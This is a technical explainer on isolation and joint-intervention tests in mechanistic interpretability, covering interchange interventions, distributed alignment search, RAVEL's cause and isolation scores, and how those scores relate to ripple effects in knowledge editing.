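# Isolation and joint-intervention tests for intervened neural representations

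## Interchange interventions and alignment maps

Isolation tests and joint-intervention tests check claims about what a neural network stores in its internal state. They are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a trained network runs. A typical claim is that a language model forms a long vector of numbers (an activation vector) when it reads the word "Paris", and that part of this vector holds the country the city is in. To test this, researchers run the model on a second text about Tokyo, copy the supposed country part of the Tokyo vector into the run on Paris, and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan. This basic experiment is called an interchange intervention, and both tests extend it. An isolation test also requires that the copying leave other facts about Paris unchanged, such as the language people speak there. A joint-intervention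 test copies several parts at once, usually from different inputs, and compares the result with what the hypothesised algorithm would output under the same changes.

### The same swap in two models

The experiment needs two models of the same task, the network and a high-level causal model. The causal model is the hypothesised algorithm written as a small graph of named variables, each with a rule that computes its value from its parents in the graph. For the task "are both of these statements true?" the graph might have two input variables, two intermediate variables that copy them, and an output variable that is true only when both intermediates are.

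An interchange intervention also needs two inputs. The base input is the one the model is processing, and the source input supplies a replacement value. In the high-level causal model, the researcher runs the source input and records the value of one intermediate variable, then runs the base input with that variable fixed at the recorded value and recomputes everything downstream. The researcher does the same in the network by recording part of its internal state on the source input, writing it into the run on the base input, and running the remaining layers.

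Every test in this area follows from one rule. Intervening on the network and reading its output must give the same answer as making the matching intervention on the high-level causal model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the strict form of the rule as an equation between the network L and the high-level causal model H:

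τ( L with intervention I, run on x ) = H with intervention τ(I), run on τ(x)

Here τ translates states of the network into values of the high-level variables. For every input x and intervention I, intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening.

Nobody can check the strict condition for every intervention on a real network, because a neuron can take any real value. Most of those values correspond to nothing in the hypothesis. Interchange interventions use only values that some actual input produced. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, prefer them because the input and the high-level causal model together determine what such a value means. Using only these values supports a weaker claim, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats as a separate notion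 called interchange abstraction. It requires the strict condition to hold only on states that arise from the model's own inputs.

Real networks rarely match a hypothesis perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output equals the high-level model's.

### A two-neuron network for "and"

Geiger and colleagues illustrate all this with a network small enough to work by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and has two hidden neurons:

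h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so this layer only rotates the input vector by 20 degrees. The output unit adds the two neurons with weights [1, 1] and a bias of −1.8, and a positive total means "true". The input [1,1] gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08. The other three inputs give negative totals, so the network computes "and" correctly, though by a thin margin.

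The high-level causal model has a variable V₁ that copies the first input, a variable V₂ that copies the second, and an output that is true when both are true. A natural first guess, that neuron 1 stores V₁ and neuron 2 stores V₂, fails an interchange intervention on neuron 1. Take [0,1] as the base input and [1,1] as the source input. In the high-level causal model, V₁ becomes true and V₂ is already true, so the output is "true". In the network, neuron 1 receives the source value 0.60 while neuron 2 keeps its base value 0.94. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false".

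So the guess does not hold strictly, though it is nearly right as a graded claim. The four possible inputs make sixteen base–source pairs, and the network's total after each swap of neuron 1 is as follows.

| Base input | Source [0,0] | Source [0,1] | Source [1,0] | Source [1,1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0,0] | −1.80 | −2.14 | −0.86 | −1.20 |
| [0,1] | −0.86 | −1.20 | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| [1,0] | −1.46 | −1.80 | −0.52 | −0.86 |
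| [1,1] | −0.52 | −0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Of these cells, the high-level causal model outputs "true" only in the four where the source input's first argument and the base input's second argument are both true. The network's output matches the model's in three of those four cells and in all twelve others, so the IIA is 15/16, or 94%.

Neuron 2 also fails once. With base [1,1] and source [0,1], the second argument is true in both inputs, so copying V₂ should change nothing. But the network's total drops from 0.08 to −0.26. Neuron 2 contains 0.34x₁ as well as 0.94x₂, so the swap also copies the source's first argument.

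The repair is to rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees before swapping:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

Substituting the formulas for h₁ and h₂ gives y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. When we repeat the failed test in the new coordinates, the base vector is (0, 1) and the source vector is (1, 1), so copying the first coordinate yields (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, a total of 0.08, and the output "true". All sixteen pairs now agree with the high-level causal model. The earlier test failed because we looked for the two variables one neuron at a time, while the hidden layer spreads each variable over both neurons.

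### Alignment maps and distributed alignment search

The backward rotation is an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses an activation vector so that each hypothesised variable has its own block of coordinates. Given an alignment map φ, an interchange intervention on a variable applies φ to the base and source activations, replaces the variable's block in the base with the same block from the source, and applies φ⁻¹ to return to neuron values. Because φ is invertible, a swap that changes no coordinates changes nothing in the network.

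An activation vector in a language model has far more coordinates than a few variables need. The remainder consists of the coordinates that the alignment assigns to no variable and the token positions it does not touch. These keep their base values during the swap. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes these parts of the network as "forgotten", a term that suits the high-level causal model but is misleading for the network, because later layers still use them. In the two-neuron example, the remainder is empty.

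Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by gradient descent. The researcher first picks a layer and a number of coordinates for each variable. Each training example has a base input, one or more source inputs, a choice of variables to swap, and a target, which is the high-level causal model's output under that swap. The researcher performs the corresponding swap in the network using the current rotation, computes the cross-entropy loss between the network's output distribution and the target, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the loss. The network's weights stay frozen. The loss compares only final outputs, so training doesn't directly test whether each block of coordinates holds its variable and no other.

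In the first experiment with the method, a small feed-forward network computed whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation: (w = x) = (y = z). The high-level causal model had one variable for each of the inner equalities. The best learned rotation of the first layer reached an IIA of 100%, against 60% for the best alignment found by a brute-force search over groups of neurons. A second experiment used BERT, an early language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. Its causal model had a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "taxi" entails "car". IIA was again 100%. But a second rotation, learned inside the block for entailment, split that block almost perfectly into parts that held the identities of the two words. The block therefore stored the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation, rather than the relation itself.

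Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates per token, so the rotation is a matrix of 16.8 million numbers. Their variant, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates each block should have. The task was to answer "yes" only if a price lay between two bounds, and Alpaca was correct 85% of the time. A high-level causal model with a variable for "the price is above the lower bound" reached an IIA at or above that figure. A rival model, in which Alpaca compares the price with the midpoint of the interval, peaked at about 72%. A random rotation already scored about 60% on the midpoint hypothesis, compared with about 50% on the first, so the 72% is a weaker result than it looks. Learning the whole matrix takes a lot of compute, and *RAVEL* (2024), a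 benchmark that scores how well such methods separate the attributes of an entity, uses a version of DAS that learns only the few directions making up the block.

### Larger classes of map

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the blocks it defines are always at right angles to one another in the original space. The definition of an alignment map does not require this. Geiger and colleagues note in the appendix to the DAS paper that an invertible non-linear function might suit variables on a curved surface, though they doubt that networks would often require one.

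The next broader class is general invertible linear maps, which can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it. A swap reads coordinate i by taking the inner product of the activation vector with row i of the map's matrix, and writes a new value by moving the activation vector along column i of the inverse matrix. These two directions are the same for a rotation but can differ for a general linear map, so the swap may measure the difference between base and source along one direction and move the activation vector along another.

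*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example of what the extra freedom does. Small recurrent networks learned to read a run of tokens and then produce the same number of tokens. When the task used the same token for both phases, rotations gave low IIA. On the same networks, linear maps gave more than 95% both for a program that counts up and then back down to zero and for a program that keeps two separate counts and stops when they are equal. The two programs are closely related, because the single count of the first is the difference between the two counts of the second, and linear maps reached only 89% for another program on these networks. Still, a high score under a linear map was a poor guide to which of the two programs the networks used.

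Alignment maps can also be nonlinear, for example when they are invertible neural networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses one such design, the reversible residual network, which can represent more complex maps as its depth and width increase. Here, an expressive map is one from any class larger than the rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that if the class is unrestricted, then under fairly mild assumptions some map will fit any algorithm to any network, so finding a fit is then uninformative. The choice of class is therefore part of the hypothesis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defines a system as implementing an algorithm only relative to a "suitable class" of translations, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats the class as an assumption about how networks encode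 information.

### Which interventions the score covers

IIA is an average over interventions that the researcher must choose. Pîslar and colleagues note that the theory does not specify which ones to evaluate, and the general definition of approximate abstraction takes a probability distribution over interventions as an input. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, therefore take a high IIA as support for a correspondence only on the evaluated pairs.

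In the "and" network, IIA depends on which input pairs are sampled. With neuron 1 standing for V₁, IIA is 94% over all sixteen pairs, 100% if the pair with base [0,1] and source [1,1] is left out, and 75% over only the four pairs where the swap should change the output. An intervention that copied nothing would also score 75% over all sixteen pairs, because in twelve of them the correct output is the one the network already gives. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses this dependence by searching for subsets of inputs on which swaps in both directions agree for every variable. Here, removing either [0,1] or [1,1] from the inputs would leave such a subset.

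A sample can also fail to reveal that an intervention copies too much. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers, and tested a high-level causal model whose single intermediate variable is the total. IIA was perfect at every layer, including the first four, where other tests found the three numbers still separate and no addition done. The block was large enough to carry over all three of the source's numbers, which made the network output the source's total. Whenever the expected output is the source's answer, overwriting everything passes as easily as overwriting one variable. An isolation test can detect the excess copying because it includes interventions that should leave something unchanged.

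Samples also differ in how many variables they swap at a time. In the original DAS experiments, training for two-variable hypotheses mixed single swaps with swaps of both variables from two different source inputs. The Alpaca experiments used one source input per intervention. A score from single swaps doesn't show whether two blocks still work when they are filled from different sources at the same time. Joint-intervention tests include these combinations, which no single input may ever have produced.

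## How cause and isolation scores are computed

An isolation test needs a network that stores several facts about the same entity and prompts that elicit each fact separately. *RAVEL* supplies such prompts for five types of entity. Every entity has a value for every attribute of its type, so researchers can swap one attribute and check all the others.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes (number of distinct values) |
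|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | country (158), continent (6), language (159), time zone (267), latitude (122), longitude (317) |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | field (7), award year (118), birth year (145), country of birth (81), gender (4) |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular (986 each) |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | biological category (29), colour (12), size (4), texture (2) |
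| Occupation | 799 | 50 | duty (650), gender bias (9), industry (280), work location (128) |

A city's attributes are related in different ways. Its country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its time zone is a good predictor of its country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are less closely related, though the answers to both are numbers of the same kind.

The tests use two kinds of prompt. An attribute prompt names an entity and leads the model to state one attribute, as in "Paris is in the continent of". It can be a plain sentence or a data record with the last field blank, and either form may begin with solved examples. An entity prompt mentions an entity without prompting the model for an attribute, as in "Tokyo is a large city". Most entity prompts come from Wikipedia. The base input must be an attribute prompt because the test scores the model's answer, but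 the source input can be either kind.

Neither score means much for facts the model gets wrong before any intervention. If a model already answers that Paris is in Germany, a swap that changes nothing leaves a wrong answer, which would count as a failure of isolation. *RAVEL* therefore keeps the entities and templates on which the model under study is most accurate. For Llama2-7B, this left 800 cities and 90 city templates, on which the model was right 97.1% of the time. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a wider benchmark that includes the questions on a city's country, continent and language, instead discards the individual prompts that the model answers incorrectly. Before this filtering, Gemma-2 2B answered 70.5% of the prompts correctly and Llama-3.1 8B answered 66.5%.

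The benchmark separates training data from test data in two ways. The entity split trains on half of the entities and tests on others, using the same templates for both. The context split trains on half of the templates and tests on others, using the same entities for both. The entity split can be much harder for linear classifiers that predict an attribute from Llama2-7B's activation vectors. These classifiers reached 99% or 100% on the context split for every attribute, but on the entity split they reached 96% for continent, 13% for longitude and 0% for a verb's past tense. A classifier that has seen a verb in training can memorise its past tense. An alignment map might memorise answers in the same way, and the entity split checks for this. However, most of the methods that *RAVEL* tested with interventions scored about the same on both splits.

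### From Tokyo to Paris

Suppose a researcher has an alignment map with a block of coordinates for continent. The researcher runs the network on a source input, "Tokyo is a large city", and records the continent block at the last token of "Tokyo". *RAVEL* uses layer 16 of Llama2-7B's 32 layers. The researcher then runs the network on a base input, "Paris is in the continent of", and replaces the continent block at the same layer and the last token of "Paris" with the recorded one. The output should change from "Europe" to "Asia".

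The researcher then repeats the swap on "People in Paris speak", with the same block and the same source. The output should still be "French". If it becomes "Japanese", the block carried Tokyo's language along with its continent. Any other wrong answer is also a failure, because the swap should leave the language unchanged.

One vector can serve both prompts because these models process text from left to right. The network computes the vector at "Paris" before it processes "is in the continent of", so the vector is the same whichever question follows. Templates with solved examples are an exception, because the examples indicate the question before "Paris" appears.

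A single pair of inputs can also serve both tests. One item in *RAVEL*'s data pairs the base input "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in" with a source sentence about southern Vancouver. The correct answer is labeled as "Canada" if the researcher swaps the country block and "Japan" if the researcher swaps any other attribute's block.

Both labels come from the same high-level causal model, which Mueller and colleagues write out. One variable records which attribute the prompt is about, and three others hold the city's country, continent and language. The output is the value of whichever of the three the prompt is about. If we set the continent variable to Tokyo's value, the output becomes "Asia" on a continent prompt but stays "French" on a language prompt, where the output does not use the continent variable.

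Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, condense this into one line:

expected answer = γ · (source's value) + (1 − γ) · (base's value)

Here γ is 1 if the base prompt is about the swapped attribute and 0 otherwise. The values are probability distributions over the possible answers. An isolation test is thus an ordinary interchange intervention with γ = 0, for which the causal model predicts no change.

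### The three formulas

Write A for the target attribute, b for the base entity and s for the source entity, so that A(b) is the correct value of A for b. Let x_A be a prompt about attribute A of the base entity, and x′ any prompt that mentions the source entity. Finally, let swap_A(x, x′) be the network's output on x after the researcher has copied A's block from x′. The scores are:

Cause(A) = share of pairs for which swap_A(x_A, x′) = A(s)

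Iso(A) = average, over every other attribute B, of the share of pairs for which swap_A(x_B, x′) = B(b)

Disentangle(A) = ½ · [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

The score for an entity type is the average Disentangle score over its attributes, and the overall score is the average over the five types.

The formulas give the two halves equal weight, whatever the number of attributes. Without that, Iso would swamp Cause. Cities have six attributes, so if a researcher spread base prompts evenly over them, five in every six would be about something that should not change. A map that changes nothing would then score 83%. Mueller and colleagues report a single IIA instead of two scores, but they make half of the base prompts about the target attribute, so their figure is also an average of a cause rate and an isolation rate. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, trains on equal numbers of cause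 and isolation examples for the same purpose. (A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a small number of active features out of many thousands.)

### Changing nothing and replacing everything

The average can be misleading on its own, even with equal weights. The next table gives the scores of four extreme maps, assuming that the network outputs every fact correctly and that the base and source entities share no values.

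| Effect of the swap | Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Replaces everything about the entity | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Destroys what the vector held | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes the target and nothing else | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A score of 0.5 can therefore come from a map that has found nothing or from one that copies the whole entity. *RAVEL*'s results for the entity split include both cases. A block for the past tense of verbs, chosen using a method based on principal components, scored 95.3% on Cause and 4.6% on Iso. A block for the size of objects, chosen using a method that selects individual neurons, scored 2.0% on Cause and 98.0% on Iso. Both averages round to 50%, although the first block swaps nearly every property of a verb and the second does almost nothing.

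Actually replacing the full vector at the entity's last token did worse than the table suggests, averaging only 40.5% on the entity split and 39.5% on the context split. This is probably in part because the network also holds information about the entity elsewhere. A long name has earlier tokens, which keep their base values, and by the later layers the network will already have moved some of the information to other positions. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, saw such a move in GPT-2 small, where swaps at the city token lost their effect after layer 7. The network can also respond to a half-replaced entity with an answer that belongs to neither entity, which fails both checks.

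The third row of the table matters mostly for maps that are not exactly invertible. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activation it encodes, so encoding and decoding already changes the network. Chaudhary and Geiger measured this effect without swapping anything. At layer 1, GPT-2 small kept about half of its knowledge of the test cities with one of their four autoencoders and practically none with another. No choice of features can produce a high Iso after such a loss, and the low score reflects the poor reconstruction as much as any mixing of attributes.

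### Entities that share a value

The table was also limited to pairs whose base and source have different values, but the formulas do not require this. For example, Paris and Berlin are both in Europe, so if a researcher copies everything about Berlin into the run on Paris, the network still outputs "Europe" for a continent prompt. The pair then counts in favour of isolation even though the swap copied the continent too.

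If a share q of the pairs agree on the other attribute, a map that replaces everything gets an Iso of q instead of 0, and its average of Cause and Iso rises to (1 + q)/2. Agreement on the target inflates Cause in the same way. If a share p of the pairs agree on the target, a map that changes nothing gets a Cause of p and an average of (1 + p)/2.

Chaudhary and Geiger tested whether GPT-2 small represents a city's country separately from its continent, using 40 cities whose names are single tokens. Their baseline learned which individual neurons to swap for each attribute.

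| Target | Neurons swapped | Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 89% | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| Continent | 12% | 48% | 97% | 72% |

An average of 71% or 72% probably means the method failed to separate the two attributes. Suppose the two cities share a continent in 46% of the pairs, which is plausible for a list of 40 cities whose pairs include each city with itself. Replacing everything would then score (1 + 0.46)/2, or 73%, when the target is country, and changing nothing would score the same when the target is continent. The neuron baseline seems to have found these two solutions, one for each attribute. DAS scored 94% and 96% at the same layer, so the attributes were separable there, but the neuron baseline did not separate them.

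A random block gives a useful baseline for comparing scores. Muratore and Mathis swapped random blocks in Gemma-2 2B on the data of Mueller and colleagues. Averaged over layers, the random blocks scored 61% for continent, 55% for language and 50% for country. Pairs that already share a value would produce this pattern. If a random block changes no answers, the formula above implies that 22% of the pairs already agreed on continent, 10% on language and almost none on country. Replacing the full vector scored lower, at 48%, 45% and 49%. A method that scores 60% on continent therefore does no better than a random block, while 60% on country would be a modest gain.

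The original benchmark seems to avoid the problem for Cause. The neuron selection for object size left nearly all answers unchanged, and its Cause score was 2.0%. Size has only four values, so randomly paired objects would share a value at least a quarter of the time, and a swap with no effect would score at least 25%. The low score suggests that the pairs were chosen to differ on the target attribute. This does not prevent the problem for Iso, because two cities in different countries can still share a continent or a language. To prevent it, the pair must differ on the attribute in the prompt.

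The cleanest remedy is to drop the pairs that agree. A researcher who knows q can instead correct the score afterward. For example, if 40% of the pairs share a continent and Iso on continent prompts is 70%, the shared pairs account for 40 of those 70 points. The other 30 points come from the 60% of pairs that could have exposed a copied continent, so only half of those pairs passed.

### The size of the block

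The researcher has to choose how large a block of coordinates to replace. *RAVEL* varied the size from about 1% to about 50% of the available coordinates. Larger blocks generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

Suppose coordinates 1 to 4 of a network's representation hold the country and coordinates 4 to 7 hold the language. Swapping coordinates 1 to 3 leaves the language intact but moves only part of the country, so some answers will not change. Also swapping coordinate 4 moves the rest of the country but disturbs the language. No block of these coordinates scores well on both cause and isolation. A different map might produce one that does, if the network uses separate directions for the two attributes and the overlap comes only from our choice of coordinates.

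Each published pair of Cause and Iso scores therefore reflects one choice of block size. For DAS, *RAVEL* tried blocks of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 coordinates out of 4,096 and kept the size with the best Disentangle score on development data, which was 512 or 2,048 for most attributes. Mueller and colleagues fixed the size at an eighth of the vector. A method can raise its Cause score just by using a bigger block, so a fair comparison holds the size constant or plots Cause against Iso over several sizes. Muratore and Mathis hold it constant, using the same number of coordinates for DAS, their own method and the random baseline.

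### Which variables should stay fixed

The formula for Iso requires every attribute other than the target to stay unchanged, and it weights these attributes equally. This assumes that no attribute depends on another. The assumption is explicit in the causal model of Mueller and colleagues, where country, continent and language are each looked up directly from the city.

A network might instead look up the country Paris is in and then work out the continent from that, in which case changing the country to Japan should also change the continent to Asia. The next table compares the two graphs, with Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source.

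| Variable set to Tokyo's value | Prompt about | Siblings | Continent computed from country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Country | Japan | Japan |
| Country | Continent | Europe | Asia |
| Continent | Country | France | France |
| Continent | Continent | Asia | Asia |

The graphs differ in one row. After a country swap, answering "Asia" to a continent prompt counts as a failure under the sibling graph but is the only correct answer under the other graph.

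By the definition of an interchange intervention, a variable must keep its base value if no path of arrows leads to it from the target. If there is such a path, the variable must take the value that the causal model computes after the swap. Isolation is required only of variables without such a path, but the test for the others is also strict, since "Africa" would be as wrong as "Europe" in the second row. Otherwise, a researcher could explain away an isolation failure by drawing an extra arrow. An added arrow leads to a new prediction, which the researcher can check on fresh pairs.

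An intervention overrides a variable's usual causes without changing them, so changing the continent should leave the country unchanged under both graphs, even though this puts Paris in both France and Asia. Variables that are only correlated with the changed one should also stay the same. A city's time zone is strongly correlated with its country, but swapping the country must leave the time zone unchanged unless the graph has an arrow from country to time zone.

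Because the scores treat all attributes equally, a correct alignment can lose points. If a network computes continent from country, an alignment that captures this perfectly fails the isolation check on continent prompts whenever the two cities are on different continents. If no pairs share a continent, the alignment fails on one of the five attributes besides country, so Iso for country cannot exceed 0.8 and Disentangle cannot exceed 0.9. If the network also computes language from country, the limits drop to 0.6 and 0.8.

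*RAVEL* acknowledges that country entails continent, and that a network may not allow a perfect score on both cause and isolation. It treats attributes that resist separation, such as country and language, as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge. That is reasonable, but the score alone does not show why the attributes resist separation. The network may compute one attribute from the other, it may store the two in overlapping directions, or the search may have missed a better map.

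The first two explanations are hard to separate with ordinary inputs. Suppose a country swap turns "Europe" into "Asia". The network may have computed the continent from the new country, or the country block may have already contained Tokyo's continent. Since every city in Japan is in Asia, both explanations predict the same answer for every source. A joint intervention that takes the country from Tokyo and the continent from Cairo can help. Both graphs then predict "Africa", but a country block that also holds a continent would pull the answer towards "Asia".

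The correct causal graph can also depend on the layer. For example, a network might compute the continent from the country at layer 5 and carry both forward. Swapping the country at layer 3 would then change the continent, but swapping it at layer 16 would not, because by then the continent is stored in the remainder, which the swap doesn't change. The sibling graph would therefore be correct at layer 16, even though the network computed the continent from the country. Passing an isolation test shows which variables are separate from that layer onwards, but not how the network computed them.

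### Ripple effects of knowledge edits

Research on knowledge editing has faced the same question about what should change. An edit alters a fact stored in a language model, usually by permanently changing its weights, whereas an interchange intervention affects a single run. For years, the standard tests checked whether the model had adopted the new fact and kept unrelated ones. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that these tests leave out facts that follow from the edit. If a model is edited to place Rome in France instead of Italy, it should also place the Colosseum in France and change its answer about which language is spoken in Rome. They called these further changes ripple effects.

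Their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers 54 relations. For each one, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand the other relations that depend on it. For example, changing someone's mother may also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. Two of the six criteria use this list directly. Logical Generalization tests whether the dependent facts take their new values, and Relation Specificity tests whether the remaining facts about the same entity stay the same. Together they apply the rule from the previous section, with the list in place of the arrows. A third criterion, Compositionality, covers questions that pass through the edited fact, such as the profession of a person's new sibling. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models do worse on such questions as the number of steps grows.

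The two lines of work disagree about whether changing a city's country should also change its language. In *SAEBench*'s account of the isolation test, a good intervention makes the model place Paris in Japan but keep French as its language. For Cohen and colleagues, an edit that moves Rome to France fails if the model still gives Italian as the city's language. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) also uses "ripple effect" differently from Cohen and colleagues, to mean a side effect on other facts, which editing methods should eliminate completely.

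The verdicts differ because model editing and isolation tests have different purposes. Editing is meant to leave the model's beliefs consistent, so the list of dependent facts comes from logic and knowledge of the world. An isolation test is meant to locate a variable inside a network, so the list has to come from the hypothesised causal graph. A network may well have learned the language of Paris directly from text about Paris, rather than inferring it from the country. In that case, "French" is the right prediction after a country swap, even if it doesn't match the new country.

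World knowledge does not settle which facts an edit should affect. Cohen and colleagues say that the singer Prince's mother should stay the same when his siblings are changed. Elsewhere they give a rule that derives a person's mother from the mother of that person's sibling, so changing a sibling could also change the mother. They concede that it is unclear how to determine the affected facts automatically. This is less of a problem for an isolation test in one respect, because the researcher has to commit to a graph before running it.

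Their results show why it helps to score dependent and independent facts separately. They counted only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. After edits with ROME, a method that rewrites a fact through a small change to the weights, GPT-2 XL gave the right new value for 26.5% of the questions on dependent facts and kept the right old value for 37.6% of the questions on independent facts, which should not have changed. So the edits often failed to update dependent facts and often changed answers about independent ones. In a sample of 200 failures of ROME on GPT-2, the model gave its original answer in 27% of cases. A check that counts every unchanged answer as correct would have scored these as successes.

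Cohen and colleagues compared editing a model's weights with ROME to leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". The models they tested are older, but the results bear on which graph might suit a language model. For edits to well-known entities, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 57.2% of the Logical Generalization questions correctly with the fact in the prompt, against 22.0% after ROME. The model could often work out the consequences of a fact in its prompt, but did so much less often when the edit was in its weights. One explanation is that it had stored many of the dependent facts separately and looked them up without going through the edited one, as in the sibling graph. ROME may also have damaged the model in other ways, so the comparison is only a hint that a logical connection between two attributes is a poor reason to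 assume an arrow between them in the network.

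## What happens when maps are trained to isolate

A map can fail an isolation test because nobody trained it to pass one. When *RAVEL* applies DAS to the continent of a city, every training prompt is about the continent, so a block that copies everything about the city does as well as one that holds only the continent. The obvious remedy is to add prompts about the other attributes and train the map to leave the answers to those prompts unchanged.

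### A loss with two parts

*RAVEL* does this with a multi-task objective. In the notation of the score formulas, with k for the number of attributes and CE for cross-entropy, the loss for attribute A is:

L(A) = CE[ swap_A(x_A, x′), A(s) ] + 1/(k − 1) · Σ CE[ swap_A(x_B, x′), B(b) ]

The sum runs over every attribute B other than A. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer after the swap.

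The term before the plus sign is the cause loss, which is small when copying A's block makes the source's value of A likely. Each term in the sum is an isolation loss, which uses the same block and source but a prompt about a different attribute, and is small when the base's value of that attribute stays likely. Dividing by k − 1 gives the isolation losses together the same weight as the cause loss, however many attributes there are. The expression is therefore a version of the Disentangle score that gradient descent can use, with log-probabilities in place of right and wrong answers.

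Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to whichever answer its internal state supports and 0.05 to the rival answer, giving losses of 0.1 and 3.0. A block that copies the whole city has a cause loss of 0.1 and an average isolation loss of 3.0. A block that changes nothing has a cause loss of 3.0 and an average isolation loss of 0.1. Both total 3.1, while a block that moves only the target totals 0.2. If the network has no such block, training can end up with one that copies nearly everything or changes almost nothing.

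*RAVEL* applies the objective to two methods. Multi-task DAS (MDAS) learns directions, as DAS does. Multi-task differential binary masking (MDBM) learns which individual neurons to swap. Its mask starts with fractional weights that mix base and source values, and training gradually pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The single-task version, DBM, penalizes large masks. MDBM generally worked better without this penalty, because the isolation losses already discourage swapping neurons that are not needed for the target.

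### The 2024 results on Llama2-7B

The original experiments used a model that is now old, but they remain the broadest comparison of methods. The scores below are percentages averaged over all five entity types.

| Method | What it swaps | Entity split | Context split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Principal components that help a classifier predict the attribute | 39.5 | 39.1 |
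| Sparse autoencoder | Features that help a classifier predict the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Directions that a linear classifier needs to predict the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | Neurons, from the cause loss alone | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | Neurons, from both losses | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Directions, from the cause loss alone | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | Directions, from both losses | 60.1 | 65.6 |

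A map that changes nothing would score about 50, or slightly less, because Llama2-7B gets a few percent of the prompts wrong without any swap. Most methods score close to or below that. Even MDAS scores only 10 to 16 points above it.

The breakdown by attribute in the paper's appendix helps explain the scores below 50. On verbs, PCA had a Cause score of 78.6% and an Iso score of 4.0%, so its blocks replaced nearly everything. On cities, it scored 42.2% and 35.2%, so it often failed to install the source's value and usually damaged the other answers. For most attributes, PCA did best with the largest block tested, which made it similar to full replacement, and the overall scores of the two methods are within about a point of each other.

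The sparse autoencoder had a different problem. On occupations, its swaps seldom changed the target attribute (a Cause score of 19.1%), yet more than a third of the answers about other attributes were wrong afterward (an Iso score of 63.0%). Features that mix attributes or imperfect reconstruction could explain some of these errors.

The overall averages also obscure what multi-task training did. The next table compares DAS with MDAS on entities that neither had seen in training.

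| Entity type | DAS Cause | DAS Iso | DAS average | MDAS Cause | MDAS Iso | MDAS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |
| Nobel laureate | 36.6 | 74.3 | 55.5 | 34.0 | 87.6 | 60.8 |
| Verb | 52.3 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 8.8 | 90.2 | 49.5 |
| Physical object | 38.1 | 84.0 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 88.0 | 60.9 |
| Occupation | 38.7 | 64.9 | 51.8 | 28.5 | 83.4 | 56.0 |

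Iso rose and Cause fell for every entity type. For cities the change was worthwhile, since Iso gained 38 points and Cause lost 16. For verbs, neither map was useful. DAS changed the past tense to the source's in 92.0% of cases but left only 11.9% of the other answers intact, so it had copied the whole verb. MDAS left 88.4% of the other answers intact but changed the past tense in only 1.2% of cases, so the intervention had almost no effect.

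There may be no block at this point in the network that holds the past tense alone. The past tense and the third-person singular both follow from which verb it is, so the network could store the verb's identity and work out the forms later. Either way, an Iso score of 90% on verbs is not evidence of isolation when the Cause score is 9%.

### Attributes that stayed entangled

In the city data, swapping the continent block with DAS also changed the time zone to the source city's in 62% of cases. Some of this comes from the form of the answers, because many time zones begin with a region name, as in "Asia/Shanghai". MDAS, which is trained with the multi-task objective, removed most such side effects and separated language from continent.

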